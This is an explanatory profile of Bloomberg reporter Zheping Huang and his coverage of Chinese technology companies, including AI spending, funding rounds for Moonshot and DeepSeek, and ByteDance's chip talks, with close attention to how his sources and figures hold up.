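# Zheping Huang: From Quartz to Covering Chinese Technology and AI at Bloomberg

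## Huang's career and his reporting from the scene

Zheping Huang covers Chinese technology companies for Bloomberg News, where he has worked since 2019. Before that he wrote about China for Quartz, an online business publication, and about technology for the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. People who read AI news mostly know him from his byline on stories about Chinese companies raising money for AI or looking for chips to run it on.

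Huang came to AI fairly late in his career. At Quartz he wrote about almost anything that happened in China, and at Bloomberg he spent much of his time on video games, short video, online shopping and cryptocurrency. His beat shifted toward AI after several of the companies he already covered invested in it.

### From Hong Kong to Bloomberg

*Growing in an international media organisation* (2016), a profile by the University of Hong Kong's Journalism and Media Studies Centre (JMSC), gives the fullest account of how Huang started. A Shanghai native, he took the centre's master's degree in journalism. He interned at Quartz over the winter break, first assisting reporters and then writing short news items. He stayed on part-time through the second semester and became a reporter in Hong Kong after he graduated. By 2015 he was covering a "Love and Marriage Expo" in Shanghai for a story about single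 people in China. Parents looking for a match there considered him too, but lost interest when he told them he was born in 1992.

Huang was the only Chinese national among the five reporters on Quartz's Asia team. "My stories were really horrible at the beginning," he said of his first months there. He struggled with English and had no contacts, and he told JMSC that he couldn't reach an equity analyst when he needed one for a story about shares. His early lack of contacts is notable in hindsight because much of his later work depends on anonymous sources. He was better prepared for financial reporting, since he had taken all three of his degree's business and finance electives. An assignment on stock markets turned out to be practice for the stock stories he wrote at Quartz.

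A five-person team covering a continent had little room for specialists, and Huang wrote about many subjects in those years, with technology only one of them. Government Executive, an American publication for federal officials, republished his Quartz stories on a Kushner Companies pitch that offered Chinese investors a route to US citizenship if they put $500,000 into a Jersey City building, on a letter from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping, and on the American underwater drone that China seized and then returned. With Josh Horwitz, he wrote about how foreign leaders tried to discredit the Panama Papers. The World Economic Forum republished other stories of his, on China's slowing economy, Hong Kong office rents, the Communist Party's congress, cryptocurrency and a state company's research into a "high-speed flying train".

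Chinese technology became Huang's main subject at the South China Morning Post. His bylines there date from late 2018 and early 2019 and include a story on China's regulation of games. The paper belongs to Alibaba, a shopping and cloud-computing group that is one of China's biggest technology companies, and discloses this in its AI coverage, for instance in *‘Made in China 2025’*. There is no evidence that the ownership affected Huang's reporting, but readers of those stories should probably know about it.

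His Bloomberg bylines begin in August 2019 and were still appearing in 2026. He may have joined the company some weeks before the first one.

### The companies he covers

Five companies recur in this beat. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and a huge video game business. Baidu operates China's best-known search engine. Alibaba, which Jack Ma co-founded, built its business on online shopping. ByteDance owns TikTok. DeepSeek, much younger than the other four, makes large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which developers train to predict text. Its rise in early 2025 frightened investors in American technology. Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* put the resulting fall in US technology shares at $1 trillion, with the chipmaker Nvidia losing 17% in one day.

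Government policy had tied the older companies to AI years before that. In July 2017 China's cabinet published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. Quartz's article on the plan shows how the field looked at the time. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that these ambitions were shaped in part by the victories of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over Asia's best Go players. The state had already agreed to fund a national deep-learning laboratory under Baidu. Tencent had opened an AI laboratory in Seattle, and its WeChat had nearly 900 million users, which mattered because machine learning needs a lot of data. But Baidu had just lost its star researcher Andrew Ng, and a Chinese robot had scored too low for a top university on the mathematics part of the national entrance exam.

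The plan also set interim goals for China to keep pace with the leading technologies by 2020 and make breakthroughs of its own by 2025, according to the South China Morning Post. The government appointed "national champions" for specific fields: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for computer vision in medical diagnosis, and the speech-recognition company iFlyTek for voice.

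Huang's Bloomberg stories on fundraising by Moonshot, an AI start-up, and on ByteDance's search for chips are firmer evidence of his AI coverage than the earlier Quartz article. Nothing establishes that he wrote the Quartz article, and Quartz had other reporters in Asia who could have.

### How a Bloomberg story reaches its readers

Many people read Huang without ever opening Bloomberg, because other outlets republish its stories under licence. The American business magazine Fortune, for example, adds "and Bloomberg" after the reporters' names on these stories and keeps a page of those with Huang's byline.

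Fifteen of the stories on that page date from August 2021 to August 2024 and give a fair idea of the range of his work. They cover China's three-hour weekly limit on gaming for children, the return of the sitcom Friends to Chinese streaming without one of its plot lines, the return of Warcraft, TikTok's legal fight with the US government and the resignation of a Baidu executive after an uproar over work culture. One of the fifteen headlines is about AI. In June 2024, Huang reported that ByteDance was talking to the American company Broadcom about an AI processor. Fortune chose these stories, and an editor picking for American business readers will take a story about TikTok over one about a Chinese start-up's accounts, so the list probably understates how much he wrote about AI by then.

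He shares the byline with named colleagues on six of the fifteen stories. One of the six covers an internal memo from November 2023, in which Jack Ma surprised Alibaba's staff by urging the company to change course. Fortune ran the Bloomberg story with Huang's name first, followed by Jane Zhang and Sarah Zheng. The version from NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, has the same date but a different headline, and lists Zhang first. The order of names in a syndicated copy is therefore poor evidence of who did most of the work.

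A bigger risk in checking a claim about a Chinese AI company is that two or three respectable outlets may seem to confirm one another when they are all carrying the same report. If that report relies on one unnamed person, the claim still has only one source, however many websites printed it.

### A bitcoin mine in Ordos

At Bloomberg, Huang wrote about the leadership struggle at Bitmain, a Beijing company that makes bitcoin mining machines. Quartz had visited one of Bitmain's mines on August 11, 2017, when Huang was covering China for the outlet. It is unconfirmed whether he took part in the visit, so the reporting can be credited only to Quartz. It still shows what his newsroom could and couldn't learn from a visit.

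Bitcoin-mining computers around the world race to solve a mathematical puzzle about every ten minutes, and the winner received 12.5 new bitcoins at the time. More machines mean more chances to win. The mine stood in a half-abandoned industrial park outside Ordos, a coal city in Inner Mongolia that had gone through a property crash. Quartz counted about 50 workers and 25,000 machines in eight long warehouses. Of these machines, 21,000 mined bitcoin and supplied nearly 4% of the bitcoin network's computing power. The other 4,000 mined litecoin, a smaller currency.

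Electricity brought the mine there. Quartz reported that the mine used 40 megawatts and paid roughly $39,000 a day for power. That works out to about 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, including a 30% discount that the local government offered to attract companies to the park. Without the discount, the mine would have paid close to $56,000 a day.

The bitcoin network awarded 12.5 bitcoins every ten minutes, or 1,800 a day, worth $7.2 million at the August 2017 price of about $4,000. The mine's 4% share came to $288,000 a day. On these figures, electricity took around a seventh of what the bitcoin machines brought in, which explains why it made sense to put 25,000 computers in the desert. The difference between revenue and the electricity bill was not Bitmain's profit, though. The bill also covered the litecoin machines, the hardware was expensive, and the workers tended machines that earned coins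 for clients. IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China*, which also describes a visit to a Bitmain mine in Ordos, put the company's own stake in the site at about 20%.

Quartz's machine counts are consistent, since seven bitcoin warehouses with about 50 rows of 60 machines each would hold 21,000. But its comparison of the mine's electricity use to that of 12,000 homes doesn't fit, because each home would have to draw 3.3 kilowatts continuously, nearly three times the average for an American household. There is also a small difference between the feature, which puts the mine at "nearly 4%" of the network, and Quartz's photo story from the same visit, which puts it at "over 4%". A more telling slip is that the feature attributed to Bitmain the claim that this was the world's oldest large-scale mine, while the photo story stated as fact that it was China's oldest.

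Visiting the site mostly added details about the work, since Bitmain could have emailed the number of machines and the size of the bill. Fine-mesh fences surrounded each building to keep out dust and, in spring, willow fluff, because either could make a machine overheat. The fans were so loud that workers wore ear protection. Just over ten machines broke in each building on an average day, and more than twice as many in hot weather. In July, when the temperature reached 36°C, the crew could not keep up.

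The reporting is strongest on the workers. Hou Jie, 24, had first heard of bitcoin at his job interview, and two weeks into the job he described it as "a virtual currency, similar to stocks". He shared a dormitory room with seven colleagues and was planning a "long leave" of two days to help his parents on their farm. Han Lei, 28, had put about 20,000 yuan ($3,000) into litecoin and other digital currencies, though he admitted he didn't understand bitcoin. Jia Kai found the mine easy compared with his previous job at a fertiliser factory, which had damaged his health. A reader would not learn from a company filing that the people who kept 4% of the bitcoin network running regarded it as a gamble, or that the job was a step up from the local alternatives.

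Mines usually keep their operations private, however, and Bitmain had let several media organisations into this one that August, as Digiconomist's *A Deep Dive in a Real-World Bitcoin Mine* (2017) recounts. Every worker Quartz named was employed by Bitmain. Jia would not disclose his income, saying the company forbade it, and the only figure for pay, a basic 4,000 yuan (about $600) a month, came from an unnamed worker. The local government declined to comment. It's hard to know how a worker with a serious grievance would have raised it under those conditions. The complaints Quartz reported were mild: the job was "a bit dull", and fumes from a nearby pharmaceutical plant irritated Jia's nose at night.

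Huang's visit to one site also couldn't show how the whole industry worked. Ordos ran mainly on coal power, while mines in Sichuan and Yunnan used cheap hydroelectricity. When the water ran low in winter, their operators trucked the machines to places with steadier power. The visit couldn't show what the state would do next, either. Wang Wei, who ran the Ordos mine, thought the country was gradually recognising the industry. But in May 2021 the government announced a crackdown that shut down mining in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan, Qinghai and Yunnan, as Caixin Global (2021) reported from Sichuan. Villagers there had earned 100 to 200 yuan a day unloading mining machines, which some mistook for power banks brought to Sichuan to be recharged. By September 2021 Huang was covering the consequences for Bloomberg, in a story with Joanna Ossinger on whether China was finally serious about banning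 cryptocurrencies.

### Temu and the factory floor

Huang has covered Temu, the bargain shopping app, for Bloomberg. In August 2024 he was one of three Bloomberg reporters on the news that Colin Huang, the founder of Temu's parent company, had become China's richest person. In February 2025 Zheping Huang, Spencer Soper and Claire Che published a feature on Temu that drew partly on reporting from a Chinese factory, though the byline doesn't show which of them went there.

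The timing was awkward for Temu, whose US business relied on an exemption that let small parcels enter without import duty. At the start of that month, its parent lost billions of dollars in market value after a new trade order from Trump, Jason Del Rey (2025) reported for Fortune in *Temu’s owner sheds billions in value*. Temu and its rival Shein accounted for more than 30% of the small packages that entered under the exemption in 2022, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Trump ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on May 2, 2025, and for goods from every other country around the beginning of August, so suppliers could no longer avoid the tariffs by shipping through a third country.

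The order gives the date and the rule, but a reporter has to go and ask how it affected a workshop. Peng Jianshen, who runs a medium-sized denim factory in Guangzhou, told the Taipei Times that when tariffs jumped "the entire US-focused production stopped". He was speaking as an owner, about orders, and his sewing-machine operators might have talked about wages and hours instead. A factory visit in February could have picked up the worry about tariffs, but it came too early to record how the end of the exemption affected production.

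## Reporting from company results and government rules

Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba are publicly traded, so they publish accounts every quarter. That makes them easier to cover than a factory or a bitcoin mine, because Huang can read the accounts without the company's permission. Anyone who doubts a story can look up the same numbers.

### How a results story works

The reporter first compares revenue (the money that came in from customers) and profit (what is left after costs) with the same quarter a year earlier, then with analysts' forecasts. Investors have usually traded on those forecasts already, so a share price can fall after decent growth if analysts expected more. The reporter then explains what drove the results, and much of that explanation comes from the company.

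Tencent's results for April to June 2026 are typical. Revenue rose 11% to 204.8 billion yuan ($30.4 billion). That was about 1% above the 202.2 billion analysts had forecast, though Business Standard's *China's Tencent posts 11% Q2 revenue rise, profit misses estimates* (2026) treated it as in line. Net profit rose only 0.7%, to 56 billion yuan, less than analysts expected. AsiaOne's *Tencent Q2 revenue climbs 11% on AI-driven ad gains* (2026) credited the growth to advertising and games. Tencent's shares fell more than 5% the next morning. Caixin's *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026) linked the fall to worries about the cost of AI, because Tencent's free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since 2019. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company pays its running costs and buys buildings and equipment.

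The revenue and profit figures are definite, but the explanation is less certain because Tencent doesn't publish how much of its advertising revenue is due to AI.

### Alibaba's cloud plan

AI was a minor topic in Huang's business stories before the chatbot boom. Huang (2020) reported in *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud* that Alibaba would spend 200 billion yuan over three years on data centres and other equipment for its cloud business, which rents out computing power over the internet. The sum was about half the company's total revenue for its 2019 financial year. Huang mentioned AI mainly as one of the technologies the money would support, through chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model.

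The cloud division brought in only about 7% of Alibaba's revenue, but its sales rose 62% to 10.7 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2019. Huang cited Vey-Sern Ling, an analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, who said the spending should roughly match the division's revenue over the three years and keep it near break-even. That would require quarterly revenue to average about 16.7 billion yuan. At 62% annual growth, the division would have passed that level within about a year, so Ling's estimate could hold even if growth slowed considerably.

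### Games and the crackdown

Government rules give a reporter another kind of published evidence, although Chinese regulators don't always publish much. For example, publishers in China need official approval before they can sell a game, and by December 2018 regulators had approved no new titles for about eight months. State television then revealed that a new Online Games Ethics Committee had reviewed 20 games. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post story *China forms new body to review ethics risks of video games* that the committee had rejected nine and ordered changes to the other eleven.

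The broadcaster didn't name the games or the department in charge of the committee. Huang couldn't reach the regulator, which had no website or public contact details, and Tencent declined to comment. To show that the freeze mattered to the business, the South China Morning Post story cited figures from the research firm CNG, which put the industry's growth in the first half of 2018 at 5%, the slowest in at least a decade. The paper's estimate of when the freeze would end, as late as February, came from an unnamed government source.

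By 2021 the government was putting pressure on the whole internet industry. Fortune carried Huang's March story on Xi Jinping singling out "platform" companies, and his July story with Vinicy Chan on ByteDance shelving plans to sell shares to the public after regulators warned it. In early August a newspaper run by the state news agency Xinhua called games "spiritual opium", and Tencent's shares dropped by as much as 11%. Huang reported in *Tencent stock craters as investors fear Beijing will crack down on gaming* (2021), also carried by Fortune, that the newspaper's article disappeared from the web within hours and that the shares recovered somewhat in the afternoon. The story's first line gives the 11% drop, but the shares closed down 6.11%, according to Verdict.

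The rule came at the end of the month. Huang (2021), in *China goes where few parents dare to tread*, reported that minors could play online only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. That allowed them three hours in most weeks, down from an hour and a half on most days. Tencent told investors that minors brought in less than 3% of its gross games receipts in China. Four weeks earlier, Huang had reported a share of 6% for the last quarter of 2020, counting everyone under 18. The lower figure may cover a different period or a younger group, but the later story doesn't define "minors".

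Even at 6%, the direct loss from the new limit would have been small. Yet in early August Tencent had lost about 17% of its market value, or more than $110 billion, in just over a week, including the fall on the day of the "spiritual opium" article. Investors were also worried about other new rules, including those on private tutoring and food delivery, and were mostly guessing at what the government would do next. Steven Leung of the brokerage UOB Kay Hian told Bloomberg he had expected the measures to pause, "but it's not stopping at all".

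### The truce

They did eventually ease. In January 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek ran *China's Tech Truce*, which described an "uncomfortable truce" in which Xi's government would give up sudden crackdowns and make its expectations clearer, and the technology companies would accept slower growth. In 2022 Alibaba and Tencent had reported their first-ever falls in quarterly revenue and cut thousands of jobs.

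A library record credits the story to Huang, Jane Zhang and Sarah Zheng, while the digital newsstand Magzter credits Joshua Brustein and Anne VanderMey. The library record is probably right, because Huang, Zhang and Zheng also shared the byline on the Jack Ma memo later that year. Magzter may have picked up the names of the magazine's editors.

MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, gave a similar account that month in *End of tech crackdown + Covid policy + Diplomatic repackaging*. It expected the harsh investigations to end but state control to continue. In February 2023, Huang and Pei Li reported that Tencent was planning a tournament for the shooting game Valorant, an example of the milder climate. The story appears on NDTV's list of Huang's work.

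The promised predictability lasted less than a year. In December 2023 the regulator published draft limits on what players could spend in games, and Tencent lost over $40 billion in value, as Lim (2023) reported in *Shares in Tencent and NetEase plunge after Beijing surprises investors*. This time the regulator backed off within a day, promising to study the public's views, and it approved more than a hundred new games on Christmas Day, according to Fortune (2024). Reuters, citing five unnamed people, reported that the government had removed the official who oversaw the regulator. Still, investors didn't fully return. In September 2024 BNN Bloomberg reported that Tencent had lost $500 billion in value since January 2021, and Alibaba more than $600 billion since the crackdown began.

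### AI enters the accounts

The truce story already mentioned that investors were moving money toward AI and semiconductors. Over the next year, the companies began referring to generative AI, which produces text, images, video or code on request, when they explained their results.

Baidu had the most to gain, since it had released its chatbot Ernie early and could use the same technology in its advertising. Its revenue rose 6% in the last quarter of 2023, when Ernie had more than 100 million users and was starting to help ad sales, but only 1% in the following quarter. Ernie probably wasn't behind most of the 6%, because Baidu still had the chatbot and its users when growth slowed. The 6% was also measured against a weak quarter at the end of 2022, when the pandemic was still disrupting business in China. AI may have added something to ad sales in both quarters while other factors, such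 as how much Chinese businesses could afford to spend on ads, moved the total, and nobody outside Baidu could separate the two using its revenue figures.

Reporters attributed Tencent's growth in 2024 largely to its older businesses, games and WeChat. In March 2025, the company reported its fastest sales growth since 2023 and announced a sharp rise in AI spending, according to Fortune's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). At that point, AI's effect was clearer in Tencent's costs than in its sales.

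Baidu later began to report AI revenue separately. It came to more than 11 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2025, or 43% of what Baidu calls its general business, according to Business Recorder. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the quarter's total revenue at 32.7 billion yuan, so AI made up about a third of the total. Yet Baidu's full-year revenue fell 3%, because its older businesses lost more revenue than AI added.

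A separate figure for AI revenue is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the money is new. If an advertiser replaces an ordinary search ad with an AI-made one at the same price, Baidu's AI revenue rises and its total revenue stays the same. User numbers don't show this either. Ernie's assistant had 202 million monthly users in December 2025, according to Tiger Brokers' *Baidu Profit Drops as Revenue Decline Continues*, but the number of users of Baidu's main app was flat. KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth* reports a 16.2 billion yuan write-down of Baidu's long-lived assets, which pushed the company to an operating loss for the year.

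### Alibaba and Tencent in 2025 and 2026

Huang was still writing for Bloomberg in 2025 and 2026, but it's hard to say which results stories were his. No confirmed byline links him to stories about Tencent's, Baidu's or Alibaba's results from those years, and the copies of Bloomberg's Tencent stories in Fortune and the Malaysian newspaper The Star credit only Bloomberg. The results are still relevant to his beat because he has covered these companies for years.

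In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years (Fortune, 2025). That was nearly twice the amount in the plan Huang had covered in 2020, and AI was now one of the main purposes. Cloud revenue rose 36% in the last quarter of 2025, and Constellation Research's *Alibaba Cloud continues to surge in Q3* (2026) reported triple-digit growth in AI product sales. Growth that fast can start from a tiny base, so reports of it also need to give sales in yuan.

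Alibaba said in May 2026 that it expected annual recurring revenue from AI models and services to reach 10 billion yuan in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). This measure projects current subscription and usage income over a year, so Alibaba had not yet earned the full amount. The 2025 spending plan works out to about 127 billion yuan a year, more than twelve times as much, although the data centres also serve cloud customers who don't buy AI. Alibaba had just reported its first operating loss since 2021, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it would probably spend well beyond the original target.

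Tencent began reporting its AI costs separately in March 2026. According to the earnings call published by Moomoo, it spent 18 billion yuan in 2025 on its two biggest new AI products, the Hunyuan models and the Yuanbao chatbot, and planned to more than double spending on new AI products in 2026. The 18 billion excluded the cost of chips that Tencent rents to cloud customers and AI for existing products such as advertising. The Star's *Tencent to double AI spending after 13% growth* (2026) reported that Tencent would buy back fewer shares to help pay for the increase. Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026) reported that Tencent's total capital spending in 2025, on things like data centres and chips, was about 79 billion yuan and would have been higher if it could have bought more advanced chips.

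The first big product of this push was Hy3, a large language model that Tencent previewed in April 2026. Bloomberg's story presented it as a test for Yao Shunyu, the former OpenAI researcher who leads Tencent's AI work. Neither The Star's *Tencent unveils AI model in high-stakes test for OpenAI hire* nor Bloomberg Law's version (2026) names a reporter, so the story can't be credited to Huang. Bloomberg called Hy3 a big advance in reasoning and coding but gave no test scores, so readers have little beyond Tencent's own description. The story also said Tencent was catching up with ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and mentioned its stake in Moonshot and talks to invest in DeepSeek.

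Hy4 came out in November, replacing Hy3 as Tencent's best model, and ranked first among Chinese models on a public leaderboard called Agent Arena, according to Tencent's results for July to September, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026).

Those results give the best view yet of what AI costs Tencent. Operating profit, which excludes investment gains and taxes, fell 7% to 59.1 billion yuan, a drop EconoTimes reported in its headline, *Tencent Revenue Climbs 8% as Third-Quarter Operating Profit Drops 7%* (2026). A reporter who led with net profit could have reported a 0.8% rise instead. Much of the difference came from gains on investments and other items, which rose from 2.8 billion to 10.1 billion yuan and had little to do with Tencent's sales of games or ads.

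Without its new AI products, Tencent's operating profit would have grown 8% to 83.3 billion yuan, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). The comparable figure with those products appears to be 68.1 billion, which adjusts for items such as staff share awards. On that basis, the new products lost about 15 billion yuan in three months. AI spending doesn't explain the whole slowdown, because growth in the older businesses also roughly halved. In the first quarter, profit without the new products had grown 17%, KrASIA's *Tencent is putting AI into everything, but when will it pay off?* reported.

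The benefits are harder to measure. Advertising revenue rose by 6.8 billion yuan, almost half of Tencent's total growth, and the company gave some of the credit to AI that chooses and places ads. But people also spent over 20% more time on WeChat's video service, which gave Tencent more room to show ads. Cloud revenue rose 35% on demand for AI. WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for office work, had more than 10 million daily users, but KrASIA's *Tencent’s AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter* pointed out in the spring that Tencent had not disclosed the product's revenue or profit.

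Tencent's free cash flow was negative again, which Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%* attributed to AI spending. DoNews gave a positive figure of 16.9 billion yuan, which excludes advance payments for computing power. Tencent will use that computing power in later quarters, so the positive figure arguably gives a fairer picture of the existing business, but the negative one better shows how much cash Tencent was spending on AI.

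## Reporting from unnamed sources: AI funding, chips and the US-China contest

ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek are private companies, so outsiders can't look up their quarterly earnings. A reporter who wants to know how investors value Moonshot, or which chips ByteDance wants, has to ask people involved in the talks. Those people are mostly investors, bankers and employees, and many would break a contract or risk their jobs by speaking openly. Bloomberg knows who they are but doesn't publish their names.

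The usual attribution is "people familiar with the matter". The plural means at least two people spoke, but readers don't learn which side of a deal they were on. An investor who already owns shares gains from a story about a rising valuation (the whole company's worth at the price investors pay per share), and a company still raising money gains from a story that others are rushing to invest. Sources with such motives often tell the truth, but they may leave parts of it out.

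Readers can sometimes check such a story later, when the event happens or an investor has to publish its accounts. In Huang's 2018 story on the games freeze, for example, the unnamed source estimated that the freeze would end in February at the latest. Regulators began approving games again in late December, which fitted the estimate but didn't show that the source knew much.

### Moonshot's valuation

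Moonshot makes the Kimi chatbot. Yang Zhilin, who previously worked at Google and Meta, founded it in 2023. Huang has reported for Bloomberg on the company's fundraising, though he may not have written every Bloomberg story about it.

In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had raised more than $300 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Joins $300 Million Financing for China’s AI Unicorn* (2024) attributed the valuation to people who asked for anonymity because the information was private. Tencent joined the round alongside Gaorong Capital and Alibaba, which already owned a stake. Moonshot and Gaorong declined to comment.

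The figures fit what other reporters had found. Jiang had already reported in the South China Morning Post article *Hot Chinese AI start-up Moonshot in talks for new funding* that Moonshot was discussing a valuation above $3 billion and that Tencent might invest. The technology news site The Information had reported a valuation of $3 billion before the new investment. Adding the $300 million investment gives Bloomberg's $3.3 billion. This agreement supports the figures, but the same few people may have spoken to all three newsrooms.

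Insiders also confirmed to a Chinese newspaper, the Sci-Tech Innovation Board Daily, that Tencent had taken part. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Secures $300 Million in Latest Funding Round* reported this, along with rumours that Tencent had invested the entire $300 million. Bloomberg had reported only that Tencent contributed to a round of that size.

Moonshot's price rose quickly after that, mostly in the six months before May 2026:

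| Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | over $1 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| August 2024 | over $300 million | $3.3 billion |
| Late 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| Early 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion |
| May 2026 | about $2 billion | over $20 billion |

The May 2026 story took its figures from a named source, HF Capital, which had advised some of the investors and released a statement. The Edge Singapore republished the story from Bloomberg, without a reporter's name, as *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round*. HF Capital also said Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was above $200 million in April. The food delivery company Meituan led the round, and its investment arm confirmed that it had taken part. Moonshot didn't respond.

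HF Capital had worked on the deal and had a reason to make it look good, though a named source is easier to hold to account. Meituan's confirmation didn't cover the valuation or the revenue. Reports from other outlets add less support than they seem to. Jiemian's *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion* credits the revenue figure to "China Peakedness", which is probably a literal translation of HF Capital's Chinese name. If so, Jiemian and Bloomberg had the same source for that figure.

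Jiemian's figure for Moonshot's total fundraising, 37.6 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion), is a more useful check. The rounds in the table add up to about $4.5 billion. Bloomberg had reported that Moonshot was seeking another $1 billion in early 2026, which would account for most of the difference if Moonshot raised it.

From August 2024 to May 2026, the valuation rose about sixfold, from $3.3 billion to $20 billion. Investors put at least $3.2 billion in cash into the company in the three rounds after August 2024, which accounts for about a fifth of the $16.7 billion increase. The rest came from their willingness to pay more for the same business.

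At a $20 billion valuation, investors were paying about 100 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue. The ratio is rough because both figures were reported as "more than" a round number. If revenue was $250 million, for instance, investors paid 80 times that. Either way, the price made sense only if they expected sales to grow enormously. Revenue also does not account for the cost of running the models.

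The round also wasn't finished when Bloomberg reported that Moonshot "has raised" the money. The Chinese outlet LatePost had reported the deal a day earlier, and CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026), citing LatePost, more accurately described the round as on the verge of completion. A month later, Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) still described the round as close to closing, while Moonshot was already discussing the next one.

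Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune that by July that next round was nearly done, at a valuation of just over $30 billion. KrASIA put Moonshot's annual recurring revenue above $300 million that month. Revenue had grown by half in three months and the valuation had risen with it, so investors were still paying about 100 times revenue.

The figures after July are less reliable. KrASIA reported that Moonshot wanted a valuation of $50 billion before going public in Hong Kong. Sacra, a private-company research firm, says a funding round at about that valuation reportedly closed in October, at roughly 50 times the company's annualised revenue in August. That implies revenue of about $1 billion a year, more than three times July's figure. Sales may have jumped, because Moonshot released a new model, K3, in July, and most of its new users afterwards came from outside China. But the two figures may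 measure different things, and a prospectus for the Hong Kong listing would be the first good chance to check.

### DeepSeek and Huang's share of the coverage

No DeepSeek story is confirmed as Huang's. Saritha Rai and Newley Purnell wrote Bloomberg's explainer on the company in January 2025, when its model shook American technology shares, and Rai discussed its founder, Liang Wenfeng, on Bloomberg's podcast. Haze Fan and Pei Li wrote a July 2026 story about DeepSeek's fundraising. Li and Huang shared a byline on the 2023 Tencent tournament story, but Huang isn't credited on the fundraising story.

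It is also unconfirmed who wrote Bloomberg's October 6, 2026 report that DeepSeek was about to raise at least $12 billion. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) credits the report only to Bloomberg. Huang may have worked on it or on other DeepSeek stories, but no contribution by him is confirmed.

Bloomberg's DeepSeek coverage includes a rare case in which a public document provided a check on unnamed sources. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Close to Sealing $7 Billion Funding in Historic AI Deal* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek would raise about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the biggest investors in the group that had begun to sign.

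Six weeks later, the luggage company Anhui Korrun confirmed the amount Bloomberg's sources had given. Korrun, which is listed on a Chinese stock exchange, disclosed the details in a regulatory filing because one of its subsidiaries had invested indirectly in DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported from the filing that DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan and was worth more than 350 billion yuan afterwards, which means the new investors bought up to about a seventh of the company. Readers could confirm the size of the round only because a listed company had a small stake.

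Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company had told some prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round. Their sources attributed this partly to Liang's frustration over online posts about remarks he had made to investors. The posts included a supposed transcript of a meeting, and Chinese media reported that Liang had talked about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the United States in AI. Fan and Li noted that Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript, that DeepSeek might resume the talks, and that it was unclear whether every prospective investor had heard about the pause.

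DeepSeek did resume them, on a much larger scale. In July, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least 10 billion yuan. By October, according to TechNode's summary of the later Bloomberg report, it had asked for about 50 billion, and investors had offered at least 80 billion ($12 billion). The total could approach 100 billion. TechNode describes the 50 billion as DeepSeek's initial target, but the July figure was lower.

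Reuters had its own source for the October round. The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek set to net over $12b in new fundraising, source says* (2026) carried the Reuters report on the same day Bloomberg published its own. Reuters relied on one person, as the headline indicates, and that person could also have been talking to Bloomberg. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* later put the round at nearly $16 billion, based on details it had obtained. That is slightly above the top of Bloomberg's range, so "at least $12 billion" was correct but well short of the total.

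### ByteDance's chip talks

In his clearest AI story from this period, *TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom*, Huang (2024) reported on June 24 that the two companies had discussed working together on an AI processor. Broadcom designs chips for other companies.

ByteDance had good reason to want its own chip. Its chatbot Doubao had become the most popular in China that year, and chatbots need many processors to answer users. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already using or developing their own AI chips (Fortune, 2024), but they could also buy the best ones from Nvidia. ByteDance couldn't count on that, because US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

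Those rules shaped the proposed chip. Reuters had reported the project first, citing two unnamed sources. According to its account, carried in Fast Company Middle East's *TikTok owner ByteDance and Broadcom are developing an advanced AI chip*, the custom processor would use 5-nanometre technology, an advanced generation of chip manufacturing. It would comply with the US restrictions and be made by Taiwan's TSMC. ByteDance would thus get a steady supply of legal chips, though probably weaker ones than its American competitors could buy.

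Even a legal chip was politically awkward. According to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Developing 5nm AI Chip with ByteDance, Manufactured by TSMC* (2024), no Chinese and American companies had publicly announced a joint chip that advanced since Washington tightened its export controls in 2022. ByteDance, Broadcom and TSMC had little to gain from talking about the chip, and none of them responded to Bloomberg's questions.

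Huang's story was more cautious than Reuters', which said ByteDance was "working with" Broadcom on the chip. Huang wrote only that the two companies had discussed a possible collaboration. He cited Reuters for TSMC's role and for the claim that the chip would comply with US rules. That suggests Bloomberg had confirmed the talks but not those details, and that both stories relied on Reuters' two sources for TSMC's role.

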